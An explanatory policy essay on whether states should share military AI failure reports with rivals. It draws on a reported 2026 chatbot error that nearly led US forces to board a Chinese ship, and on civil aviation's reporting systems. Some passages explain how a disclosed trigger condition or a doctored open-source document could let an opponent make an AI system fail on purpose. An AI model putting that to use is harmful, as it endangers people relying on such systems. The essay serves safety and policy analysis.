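# Sharing military AI failure reports with an adversary that could exploit them

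## Military AI failures and the reports written about them

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sift intelligence, identify targets, steer drones and plan supplies. Like any equipment, these systems fail, and the consequences range from a wasted day to deaths. A failure report describes an accident, a near miss or a recurring fault so that others can learn from it. Such reports usually stay inside the force that had the failure, or go to its allies and suppliers. It is harder for a state (the sender) to decide whether to share a report with a rival (the recipient) that builds similar systems and might one day have to fight the sender's.

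A rival that knows how another country's military AI failed may avoid the same accident and be less likely to mistake a malfunction for an attack. It may also learn how to deceive or disable systems still in service. A state therefore has to weigh these benefits against the risk before sharing a failure report. If the benefits are greater, it still has to decide how much to put in the report and how soon to release it.

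### The near-boarding of a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, a false intelligence report about a Chinese ship in the Middle East circulated across the US military. Its central claim, that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program, came from a chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

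*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) recounts the incident as CNN's sources described it. An analyst at Special Operations Command queried an AI chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's manifest (its list of cargo). The chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and misidentified the cargo. With more help from AI, the analyst wrote up the answer in the military's usual reporting format, which apparently made it look like any other intelligence product. Commanders treated it as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials checked the underlying intelligence, found that the information came from a chatbot,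 and stopped the operation, and the ship continued its voyage.

This account comes from four people whom CNN did not name, and the detail about the boarding party comes from two of them. The many other outlets that ran the story were repeating CNN's report, so they don't corroborate it. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. It also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, as Feng (2026) noted in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, published in the Chinese newspaper Global Times. One source told CNN that the episode "almost started a war", but nobody can check that claim because it depends on what China would have done next. The Maritime Executive's estimate that a boarding would almost certainly have caused a significant diplomatic incident is easier to defend.

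Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly confirmed the story. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not answer CNN's requests for comment, and US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to a request either, according to the agency report in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Three days later, a New York Times reporter raised the matter at a Chinese Foreign Ministry briefing. Guo Jiakun began by saying that he was not aware of what the reporter had mentioned, according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on September 21, 2026* (2026). His reply could mean that Washington never told Beijing about the episode, but it fits about as well with the ministry preferring to keep quiet in the week of a presidential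 visit to Washington.

### Accidents, near misses and vulnerabilities

An accident is an unintended event that causes harm. A near miss is an event that would have caused harm if something had not stopped it in time. The ship case was a near miss. The error passed through the analyst, the formatted report and the commanders, and only a late check of the evidence kept it from reaching the ship. A near miss can be nearly as informative as an accident because it involves the same chain of errors.

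A failure mode is a repeatable way in which a system goes wrong, whether or not it has yet caused harm. A well-known one in chatbots, usually called hallucination, is producing fluent text that the system's evidence does not support. The Maritime Executive reports that, according to CNN's sources, comparable errors had happened before, which suggests that the ship case reflected a failure mode rather than an isolated error. A trigger condition is the set of inputs or circumstances under which a failure mode appears, perhaps an ambiguous term in a manifest or two sources that disagree. Nobody has publicly identified the trigger condition in the ship case, and the investigators may not know it.

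A failure mode becomes a vulnerability when an opponent can trigger it on purpose. In a hypothetical example, one manifest in ten thousand triggers a fault. An office that checks fifty manifests a day would encounter the fault about twice a year, on unpredictable days, and usually with cargo that nobody cares about. An opponent who knows which wording causes the fault can put that wording into a manifest he chooses, on a day when the fleet is already nervous. The rate of one in ten thousand comes from ordinary use, so it doesn't measure the risk of deliberate triggering.

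The accounts of the ship case contain no evidence that anyone planted the error. But the chatbot was drawing partly on open-source material, which outsiders write. A third country that wanted a clash between American and Chinese forces might have produced the same false report with a doctored document, and it would have looked the same to the analyst. To tell an innocent error from a provoked one, an investigator needs the inputs and some idea of who wrote them.

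It can take time to establish whether AI was at fault. After a US missile strike on an Iranian elementary school killed more than 150 people, critics quickly suspected AI. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported for the news site Semafor that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed humans instead. Those sources are unnamed, and some of them may have had reasons to protect a technology or program. Still, a failure report drafted in the first days after the strike could easily have misled its readers about the cause.

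### The parts of a failure report

A full failure report has seven fields. The ship case is a useful test of them because much about it is public, but most of the information an engineer would want is missing.

| Field | What belongs in it | What is public about the ship case |
|---|---|---|
| Event | What happened, when and where, and what harm followed or nearly followed | US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East in spring 2026, then stopped |
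| System | The product, its version and the model underneath | A chatbot, of unknown make |
| Conditions | The task, the data, the users and the pressure they were under | Wartime; an analyst working from open-source and signals intelligence about a manifest |
| Cause | Why the system, and the people around it, went wrong | The chatbot misidentified the cargo and the analyst missed it; why the chatbot erred is unknown |
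| Trigger | The exact inputs or circumstances that bring the failure back | Unknown |
| Logs | Prompts, outputs, sensor data and times | None released |
| Remedy | What the force changed afterwards | None announced |

A report's system field matters more for AI than for a hydraulic pump. Many specialised military tools are built on a base model, a general-purpose AI model trained by a company. Two tools with different names and customers may therefore share a fault, and a reader who learns which base model one tool uses can look for the same fault in others built on it.

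A failure usually has both a technical and an organisational cause. In the ship case, the technical cause is a wrong inference about cargo, which remains unexplained. The organisational cause is easier to see from outside. A chatbot's guess came to look like a finished intelligence product, and according to Schuler's summary of CNN's reporting, the military and the intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. A foreign navy that has never used this chatbot could learn from the organisational cause alone, for instance by requiring analysts to mark any passage that AI wrote. Tian Feng, a Chinese AI industry researcher whom Feng quotes, drew a lesson of this kind, which was to keep to the old intelligence discipline of checking information against several sources.

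The remedy field may be harmful to share because it can reveal the trigger condition even when the trigger field is blank. For example, if a force announces that operators must now confirm every radar contact by eye in heavy rain, every reader can infer that heavy rain triggers the failure.

### Five levels of detail

A sender can usually choose how much of the file to release, stopping at any of five levels of detail, each of which adds to the one before. The sentences in the table are about an invented coastal radar that labels passing vessels as friendly, civilian or hostile.

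| Detail level | What it adds | Example text |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | That a failure happened | "On 4 May one of our coastal defence systems malfunctioned, and we intended no hostile act." |
| Category | The kind of failure | "The system misidentified a civilian vessel as a hostile one." |
| Cause | Why it happened | "The software had learned from too few examples of small vessels in bad weather, and it gave high confidence to labels that were close to guesses." |
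| Trigger condition | When it happens again | "The error appears when heavy rain hides the stern of a vessel under 40 metres long that is moving faster than 15 knots with its transponder off." |
| Raw records | The evidence itself | "We attach the radar returns, software version, confidence scores and operator log for the eleven minutes before the alert." |

Some steps up in detail reveal much more than others. A notice gives the recipient little more than the sender's word that something broke. An engineer can use the cause to look for similar weaknesses in another radar, while the trigger condition is close to a recipe for making this one fail. Raw records let a recipient check the sender's explanation and perhaps find faults that the sender overlooked. How much each level helps or harms the two sides also depends on whether the sender has fixed the fault yet.

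Real disclosures do not always fit one level. Kuwait's disclosure of a friendly fire incident in 2026, as described in New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*, was close to a pure notice. Kuwait acknowledged friendly fire but, pending an investigation, gave no specifics on how it had occurred. Anonymous sources blamed a Kuwaiti-operated F/A-18 fighter, while the more common view was that a Kuwaiti Patriot air defence missile was responsible. The magazine treats the incident as a warning about AI, but because the weapon itself is in dispute, there is no firm basis for attributing the incident to a software fault. The ship case became public through a leak, which revealed only the category and the organisational half of the cause.

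### How armed forces handle these reports at home

States restrict failure reports within their own borders for several reasons, only some of which concern enemies. After a serious aircraft accident, the US Air Force runs a safety investigation to prevent future accidents, then a separate accident investigation to gather evidence for the public record, families, legal claims and discipline. Safety investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality. The resulting statements, analysis and recommendations are privileged, so the Air Force does not release them or use them to punish anyone. The safety investigators give the accident board factual material, such as flight data and maintenance records, but withhold the confidential testimony and their deliberations.

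The Supreme Court backed this split in *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984), when it let the Air Force withhold confidential witness statements from a party that requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. Section 2254 of title 10 of the US Code also supports it, by providing for the release of unclassified factual information about military aircraft accidents, sometimes before the final report is out. The privilege protects candour, because a mechanic who expects a court-martial will not say that he skipped a step. Classification, a separate system with its own rules, is meant to keep information from foreign powers.

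Rivals can already read many American failure reports because the Air Force publishes accident investigation reports that anyone can download. This would help them less in a case like the Chinese ship, where the factual material includes signals intelligence and classification would probably prevent the release of the kind of records that the aviation rules treat as releasable.

The Pentagon also restricts what it publishes about weapons that perform poorly in tests. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office checks whether new equipment works under realistic conditions, reports to Congress every year. For fiscal year 2021, the office produced a public edition and a fuller one marked as controlled unclassified information, a label for material that is not secret but is still withheld from general release. The Navy's Board of Inspection and Survey examines ships and grades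 their condition. In 2008, after press coverage of warships that had done badly, the Navy went further and began to classify the results. Congress later required a yearly unclassified report on the inspections. An annual summary can show whether the fleet's overall condition is getting better or worse without revealing the defects of particular ships.

Officials sometimes want to restrict an analysis even when every fact in it is already public. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, used an AI-enabled model and only open sources to simulate a war between the United States and China over Taiwan. According to the think tank, senior national security officials saw the study before publication and asked for redactions, and authorised government readers received the full text. Fox News quoted the study's explanation that the redactions were meant to stop an adversary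 from finding and exploiting American weaknesses, and from finding and repairing its own weaknesses, which the United States might otherwise have used. A Pentagon spokesperson would not discuss the redactions but said that the department is careful with information that could affect operations "if aggregated or contextualized".

Both grounds also apply to failure reports, although the study was a war game. An official who thinks this way would hesitate to send a rival a report that helped the rival's systems work better, even if it revealed nothing about American systems. The point about aggregation applies too, because ten bland category-level reports about one radar might together reveal a pattern that no single report contains.

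### Whether anyone has to report an AI failure

A military can share a failure report only if someone has written one, and the long-standing reporting duties on US forces depend mostly on an incident's consequences. Pentagon rules classify mishaps by the cost of the damage and the severity of the injuries, and a separate directive requires units to report incidents that may involve a violation of the law of war. A crashed drone falls under the mishap rules whether the fault lay in its software or its engine. The ship case fits these categories poorly because nobody was hurt, nothing broke, and US forces never boarded the ship.

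It is less clear whether American units in 2026 also have a general duty to report an AI error as such when it harms nobody. According to CNN's reporting, AI adoption is decentralised, different organisations follow different safety procedures, and there are no standardised joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in identifying and selecting targets. One command might therefore log a false cargo identification as an AI incident, another might log it as an analyst's mistake, and a third might not log it at all. The earlier errors that CNN's sources mentioned may well not have been recorded in a form that another command, let alone another country, could search.

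There seems to be no public example of two rivals exchanging written failure reports about their military AI, though a discreet exchange would leave little trace. An incident channel, an agreed line through which two governments notify each other of AI incidents, would not necessarily involve such reports, since it could carry only bare notices. Shen Yi, a scholar of cyberspace governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, asked for no more than that in response to the ship case. He told Feng that cooperation need not involve sharing core algorithms, military models or sensitive data, and that the priority should be mechanisms that keep a technical failure from growing into a security crisis. Shen was speaking as an analyst, not for the Chinese government.

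## What a state gains when a rival learns from its failures

A bare notice of the kind Shen proposed could calm a rival after an incident but would not help the rival's engineers prevent one. A state that wants its rival's systems to cause fewer accidents has to explain why its own system failed. It may also want to pool records with the rival, because some failures are too rare for either side to study alone. A state could do all this purely out of self-interest, because its own ships and aircraft operate within range of the rival's weapons.

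### Fewer accidents involving the rival's systems

A rival that reads what caused the error in the invented coastal radar can test its own radar on small vessels in bad weather. If it finds the same weakness, it can retrain the software or have an operator check such contacts. The missile battery that relies on that radar is then less likely to fire on one of the sender's patrol boats passing the rival's coast in a storm. The sender gains nothing if the rival distrusts the report, has a radar without the weakness, or does nothing to fix it.

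*AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Washington think tank CNAS, explains how such an accident could grow into a conflict. States that fear falling behind may cut testing short and field systems that fail under unfamiliar conditions. Those conditions are common where rival forces meet, as in the South China Sea or on the border between China and India. A human officer there can follow an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", but an autonomous system follows its programming even when its commander would have wanted something else. If the other side also uses autonomous systems, the two sides' systems may interact in ways that neither side's commanders expected, as trading algorithms have in financial markets. Operators also cannot call back a drone that has lost its link to them.

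Horowitz and Scharre grant that human forces cause some of the same problems. Their comparison between officers and machines is also dated, because current language models can interpret a broad instruction like the one above. It is still doubtful whether a model would do so reliably in a crisis unlike anything in its tests.

To avoid the same failure, the rival needs to know its cause. A category such as "the system misidentified a civilian vessel" describes a risk that every navy already worries about. Knowing what triggered the failure adds little unless the two states' radars run nearly the same software. But sometimes the sender doesn't know the cause. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a set of short pieces by American and Chinese experts, Sisson distinguishes model errors that engineers can identify from those they can't. When they can't, the sender can share only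 the circumstances and the records, which are also the details an attacker would most want.

There is little evidence that reports would prevent such accidents between rivals. Horowitz and Scharre cite escalatory incidents involving drones in the East China Sea, Syria and the Strait of Hormuz. Those incidents show that uncrewed craft can raise tension between states, but not that a report on an earlier failure would have prevented any of them. Horowitz and Scharre also presented their proposals as preliminary ideas for discussion. The closest precedent for learning from shared reports is civil aviation, but the airlines that share them are not preparing to fight each other.

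### Telling a malfunction from an attack

Some accidents will happen anyway. If an autonomous system fires on a country's troops, that country's government may not know whether the other side's leaders meant the attack as a signal or the system malfunctioned. Sisson divides an AI-related military crisis into four phases: a failure or a decision starts it, a platform acts, the action has effects, and the harmed state responds. An explanation sent after the event comes too late to affect the first three phases but can still change the response.

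A notice that names the category of failure may be enough to keep a rival from mistaking an AI failure for deliberate hostility. If US forces had boarded the Chinese ship in spring 2026, Washington could have told Beijing that they had acted on a false intelligence report and that it was not starting a campaign against Chinese shipping. Beijing would have needed that message within hours, probably before anyone could establish the cause, but it would not have needed to know which chatbot was involved.

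Beijing might not have believed the message, since a state that boarded the ship deliberately could say the same thing. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024), in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*, suggest that a state's claim of a malfunction may be more credible if it had already disclosed the weakness that caused the incident. Suppose a navy tells its rival in March that jamming satellite signals makes its drones lose their position, and in June one of them strays across a border during jamming. The navy's explanation would match what it said before it had any reason to make excuses.

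The earlier disclosure has to be fairly specific for this to work. A statement that AI systems can make mistakes would fit any incident, including a deliberate one. So it needs to name at least the category of failure, and preferably the cause, even though the message after the event can be short. Sun Chenghao, one of the Chinese contributors to the collection with Sisson, also wants crisis channels to include technical ways of distinguishing genuine failures from hostile acts. That would probably mean handing over some raw records.

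Shoker and colleagues' argument is sensible, but they give no case in which an earlier disclosure settled a dispute over a malfunction. They give some evidence that hostile states will keep exchanging routine information. During its invasion of Ukraine, Russia continued to share missile launch data with the United States under a Cold War arrangement. But announcing a missile launch is easier than admitting that a weapon has malfunctioned.

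### Failures too rare for one side to study

Suppose a fault appears on average once in 100,000 hours of operation, and two forces each run their systems for 50,000 hours a year. Each force can expect one case every two years. Two cases are roughly the minimum for noticing a pattern. If the cases are independent, a force working alone has about a 9% chance of seeing at least two in a given year. If the forces combine their records, the chance rises to about 26%.

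Exchanging reports helps a state learn about rare failures only if both forces' systems have the same fault and both forces report it. A state that shares its reports but gets none back learns nothing about rare failures from its rival. It may still benefit from safer rival systems or a calmer response to an accident, since neither requires the rival to report anything.

The two sides need to share only the category of each failure to count cases, as long as they sort failures the same way. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense who contributed to the same collection as Sisson, proposed that the United States and China develop a common taxonomy of failure modes and incidents. But two failures in the same category may have different causes. Engineers can check this only with each side's account of the cause, and often the trigger condition or the raw records. Pooling rare failures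 therefore requires more detail than explaining a malfunction or warning a rival about a weakness.

Sun observes in the same collection that data on real military AI failures is too scarce to calculate their probability. That shortage is a reason to pool records, but it also means that nobody can say how many serious failures are both rare and shared by the two sides. The arithmetic behind pooling is sound, but the size of the benefit is unknown without that number.

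### Which failures both sides are likely to have

A report helps a rival avoid a failure only if the rival's systems could fail in the same way. The table gives reasonable expectations about when they could, based on how engineers build these systems rather than on measurements of fielded ones. Distillation, in the second row, means training one model on another's outputs.

| What the two systems share | Failures likely in both | Failures likely in only one |
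|---|---|---|
| The same base model | Errors that come from the model's original training | Errors from later training on secret data, or from the software around the model |
| A link through distillation | Some mistakes and gaps in the original model's knowledge | Errors from the second developer's own data and methods |
| Similar sensors | Errors with a physical source, such as heavy rain on similar radar frequencies | Errors in one manufacturer's signal processing |
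| Similar training methods | Broad weaknesses, such as high confidence about unfamiliar inputs | Errors on particular inputs |

American forces have recently changed their base models. In September 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the move of classified systems off Anthropic's models was about 90% complete (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said troops who use Palantir's Maven software had tried newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, and he called the Pentagon's earlier reliance on one model a mistake. Grok and ChatGPT had joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI portal, at the end of August (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

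In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick analysed thousands of procurement documents from the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and found requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek. DeepSeek seems to be the favourite. A Reuters report in the Taipei Times (2025) counted a dozen PLA tenders that referred to DeepSeek models and only one that referred to Alibaba's Qwen, and the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of documents in six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek. Tenders don't show whether a unit put a model into service, and McFaul and Bresnick warn that public documents can't support comprehensive claims about the PLA's use of AI.

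No model appears on both of these lists. The main American models are also closed, so outsiders cannot download them and build on them. But models with different names can share a base. Recorded Future (2025), a threat intelligence company, judged that the foreign models adapted for Chinese military use very likely included some from Meta and OpenAI. According to McFaul and Bresnick, a PLA laboratory requested sixteen Nvidia chips in May 2025 for research with "DeepSeek-70B" and Alibaba's Qwen-32B. DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter model, released that January, was Meta's Llama with further training, so the laboratory probably planned to use a model with an American base. Meta has allowed US defence agencies and contractors to use Llama since 2024.

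The overlap could grow as American forces adopt more open models, which anyone can download and adapt. The Pentagon made agreements with eight firms, including Nvidia and the start-up Reflection AI, for its classified networks (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI on its classified networks*, 2026). TechSpot, a technology news site, interpreted the inclusion of Nvidia and Reflection AI as a push towards open models. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, counted over 100,000 derivatives of the open Qwen models on Hugging Face, where developers share models. Nvidia has built some of its Nemotron models on Llama and others on Qwen, though the versions it supplies for classified work may not be based on either.

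Distillation also links American and Chinese models, though more loosely. DeepSeek and other leading Chinese laboratories reportedly trained their models on the outputs of American ones, so the two countries' models could plausibly share failures, especially broad ones. But there seems to be no public case in which investigators traced failures in fielded American and Chinese systems to the same fault. A state that shares a failure report also has to guess from procurement tenders and leaks how much its systems overlap with its rival's, since the rival will not publish a list of the systems it uses.

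### Safety help for a nuclear rival

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues from the history of nuclear safety that helping a rival stay safe can benefit the country that helps. An unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed many Americans, so the United States had a selfish reason to care about Soviet safeguards. In the early 1960s, it shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) says this was possible because both governments saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation, and because the early devices were simple enough to explain without compromising sensitive information about the weapons.

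This case is firmer evidence than a thought experiment because a government gave its main enemy safety technology, but it doesn't show that the help prevented a detonation. It is also only loosely comparable to AI. A lock stops people from using a warhead without permission but doesn't make the warhead more accurate. A report on why a radar misidentifies ships may help the rival's radar identify them, which makes it a better weapon. The closest equivalent to the lock is probably the organisational part of a failure report. For example, a state can easily explain a rule that analysts must mark every passage written by AI, and doing so reveals little about the system that made the rule necessary.

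According to NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, strategic competition has derailed official engagement between the United States and China on nuclear security, and experts outside government are keeping the conversation going. The direction on AI has been more hopeful. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), from Tsinghua University's CISS, reports that the two countries' leaders agreed in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue. That is still a long way from exchanging failure reports.

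### Whether a state should want its rival's weapons to fail

A military planner might object that a state benefits when its enemy's missiles are faulty. Bucknall and colleagues describe a similar worry that a leading state may refuse to cooperate on AI safety if doing so would help its rival catch up. Horowitz and Scharre write that a state would have to weigh the danger of a rival having more effective AI systems against the danger of it having unsafe ones, and they do not claim to know which is greater.

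What a state gains when a rival learns from its failures depends largely on how the weapon fails. A missile that doesn't launch spares its target, but a radar that mistakes a fishing boat for a warship endangers everyone nearby and can start a fight in peacetime, when neither government wants one. A state that withholds its failure report can't choose which of these failures its rival will have.

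A failure report can't easily help a rival prevent accidental attacks without also making its weapons more effective against the sender. The same faulty radar might label a fishing boat as hostile one day and an attack boat as civilian the next. A rival that corrects the cause corrects both errors, and the second correction would hurt the sender in a war. The decision to share therefore depends on how likely the sender thinks a deliberate war is, compared with an accidental one. A government that expects to be attacked within a year could reasonably withhold the report. This objection is much weaker against a notice sent after an incident, because a notice doesn't help anyone repair a weapon.

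### Whether safer systems enter service sooner

A rival may be willing to use a safer system earlier and more often. Bucknall and colleagues note that advances in safety can make an AI system more suitable for deployment, and that some safety techniques also improve performance. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. More use can cancel out the benefit to the sender. If a report halves accidents per hour of operation, but the rival then runs the system for three times as many hours, total accidents rise by half.

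Horowitz and Scharre offer a partial answer, although they were writing about testing rather than failure reports. If competition pushes states to field systems before they are ready, the rival would have used its system anyway, and the help only makes that system less dangerous. Rigorous testing also takes time, so a rival that reads about a failure and decides to test for it may field its system later than planned. Horowitz and Scharre suggest limiting the risk by sharing how a force organises its tests while withholding technical information that would help a rival carry them out. However, the rival's engineers would then learn less about any particular fault.

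The effect of a failure report probably depends on whether the rival is waiting to field a system, and why. If its commanders are holding the system back because of the fault the report explains, the report may end the delay, but it can't speed up the fielding of a system already in service. The sender will seldom know which is the case, and there seem to be no public data on whether a foreign failure report has ever sped up or slowed the fielding of a military AI system.

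## How civil aviation shares failure reports, and what that depends on

Airlines and governments have exchanged failure reports for decades, so civil aviation can supply some of the evidence about sharing them that military AI lacks. Pilots read about the mistakes of crews at competing airlines, and investigators from hostile states sometimes work on the same crash. Whether armed forces could copy any of this depends on why people in aviation are willing to report and who else reads their reports.

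### From a pilot's mistake to a public record

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport near Washington flew into a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Its crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that the airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines. The United States responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which began operating in April 1976.

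The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) invites reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics, dispatchers and anyone else who notices a safety problem. In February 2026, airline and air taxi pilots filed 4,695 of the 8,846 reports, a little over half. Flight attendants filed 1,302, controllers 266 and mechanics 260.

People who have broken a rule have a particular reason to file a report. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, may still find that a pilot committed a violation, but it will not fine him or suspend his certificate if he sent a report within ten days of the violation, or within ten days of when he learned or should have learned of it. This waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and if the FAA has not found the pilot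 in violation during the previous five years.

Pilots send the reports to NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency, because they might not admit mistakes to the FAA, which can punish them. The FAA promises not to ask NASA for anything that would identify the people in a report, and NASA promises not to provide it. The FAA can still investigate a violation that a pilot has reported to NASA if it learns about the event from another source. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached. According to the FAA, nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management. The FAA is judging its own programme, but pilots would probably have stopped filing reports if breaches were common.

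Two analysts screen each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. They combine reports about the same event into one record and choose which reports need fuller analysis. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clear up a point, so the form includes the reporter's name on a detachable strip. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the reporter, who can use it as proof of meeting the ten-day deadline. NASA keeps no copy of the strip, and it destroys the original report after the analysis.

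If a report describes a continuing hazard, NASA sends an alert to whoever can fix it. It sent 36 in February 2026 and has sent more than 8,150 since the system began. NASA cannot order recipients to act, but they often do. After an alert about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport said it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge. Another alert led an FAA office to correct a chart that showed a holding pattern in the wrong direction.

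NASA then publishes selected reports, with the reporters' own narratives, in its *ASRS Database Online*. Anyone, including a foreign air force, can search the database.

About 400 reports arrived each month in the early days, and 8,841 a month in 2023. In August 2025, the trade publication AIN (2025) gave an average of 11,000 a month for that year. NASA wrote in April 2026 that monthly intake generally exceeds 10,000, though the February figure was lower, and that the total had passed 2.3 million.

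These figures reflect how willing people are to report much more than how dangerous flying is. NASA does not verify the reports, and the reference article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns against treating them as a statistically valid sample. A fall in numbers is just as hard to interpret. When regulatory violations declined in a separate programme in 2025, the body that reported the figures said safety might have improved, but cautioned that employees might be taking part less, as AIN noted. A military that started collecting reports of AI failures would have the same difficulty. Its count would probably rise at first, and a rival who saw the count might conclude that the military's systems were getting worse.

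### Investigating an accident with other states in the room

Accident investigations come under a different set of rules, which are international: Annex 13 to the 1944 Convention on International Civil Aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, maintains the annex. Under Annex 13, the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, and other proceedings deal with blame and liability.

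The state where the accident happened leads the investigation. The states where the aircraft was registered, designed and manufactured, and where its operator is based, may each appoint an accredited representative, who can examine the wreckage, see the relevant evidence and take part in reading out the flight recorders. A state whose citizens died may send an expert, who has fewer rights. These rules can entitle a state to take part in an adversary's investigation. When a Boeing crashes in Iran, for example, the United States has that right because an American company designed and built the aircraft.

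Annex 13 also sets deadlines. The state leading the investigation should send out a preliminary report within 30 days. When it circulates a draft of the final report, the other states have 60 days to comment. It should publish the final report within twelve months if it can, and otherwise issue an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident. Anyone who receives a safety recommendation from another state has 90 days to say what they will do about it. ICAO's manual for investigators adds guidance on exchanging final reports between states and on an electronic library that holds them.

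Some records stay protected, including cockpit voice recordings, witness statements, medical information and the opinions investigators express while analysing the evidence. A state may not release them for purposes other than accident investigation unless a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations. The final report may include only the parts relevant to the analysis. The aim, as with the US Air Force's safety privilege, is to keep witnesses willing to talk to investigators. The rules do not protect the aircraft's design or how it failed, and investigators routinely publish both in detail.

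None of this applies to military aircraft, because Article 3 of the convention excludes aircraft in military, customs or police service. If a military drone crashes because its software failed, no other state has a right to see the wreckage, comment on a draft or receive a report. The rules apply when a military weapon destroys a civil aircraft, but states can disagree about how far investigators may look into the weapon and the people who fired it.

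### How much safer reporting has made flying

Individual reports can describe a hazard well, but they seldom show how common it is, so aviation also pools data from many sources. *Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS)* describes the main American programme, which the FAA started in 2007. The programme combines reports from airline employees and from ASRS with data from flight recorders, radar tracks, weather observations and maintenance reports. If a pilot reports that an approach left him too high and too fast, analysts can look up how often other airlines' aircraft had the same trouble there. An airline can compare its own record with the pooled figures, but it can't see a named competitor's record.

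The best-known figure for the effect of such cooperation comes from the FAA, which says the risk of death in US commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. The agency credits the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a group of regulators and companies that studied past accidents and agreed on ways to prevent them. But it also credits new aircraft, regulations and other activities, and it does not say how much each contributed.

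Reporting can't explain the whole fall, and the dates suggest it may explain only a modest part. ASRS had already been running for 22 years in 1998, and the pooled programme started only a year before the period ended. Meanwhile, airlines were fitting equipment that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground, and the FAA required it on all large turbine airliners by 2005. It is meant to prevent the kind of accident that killed the people on the TWA flight. Deaths are also so rare in commercial aviation that a few crashes can change the rate a great deal.

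Specific changes are better evidence for the value of reports. In 1981, the FAA barred crews from unnecessary conversation during critical phases of flight, and NASA says that its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) had considerable input into the rule. Still, there is no American aviation system without reporting to compare against, and NASA acknowledges that the number of accidents prevented is unknowable.

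Safety data can also accumulate without preventing accidents. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that, over a little more than three years before the collision, helicopters and commercial aircraft near that airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. In 85 of those cases, they were much closer. These events were on record, but the FAA had left the helicopter route open. A rival that receives a military failure report may be just as slow to act on it.

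The 83% figure therefore should not be used to forecast what sharing could do for military AI. The aviation record does make it reasonable to believe that reports prevent some accidents, particularly when one agency can order everybody to fix the problem.

### Hiding who erred and hiding what went wrong

NASA's analysts de-identify reports by removing whatever would show who was involved. They keep the details of what happened, because other pilots can learn from those details.

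Suppose the operator of the invented coastal radar filed a report under the same rules. The published version would leave out his name, his unit and perhaps the date. It would keep the whole trigger condition, from the heavy rain to the silent transponder, because other operators of the same radar need it to avoid repeating the error. An enemy could use the same details to cause the error on purpose.

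A state that sends a failure report to an adversary has to hide how to make the failure happen again, which de-identification does not remove from the report. It has less need to hide its identity, because the adversary usually knows which state sent the report, and after an incident the sender wants the adversary to know.

A pilot can learn nearly as much from an anonymous report of a near-collision as from one that names the captain, but a radar engineer learns very little from a report that omits the failure's cause or trigger condition. Aviation's main privacy technique, removing names, therefore solves a problem that hardly exists between rivals. No equally simple technique hides an exploitable weakness while keeping the report useful.

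Information that identifies the operator overlaps with information an enemy could exploit. The name of a unit can reveal where a system is located, and a software version can show which other systems have the same fault. Armed forces also need to protect the people who report, or they will have no reports to share. A military report might therefore be edited twice, first to remove the operator's identity before it circulates at home, and then to remove what an enemy could exploit before it goes abroad.

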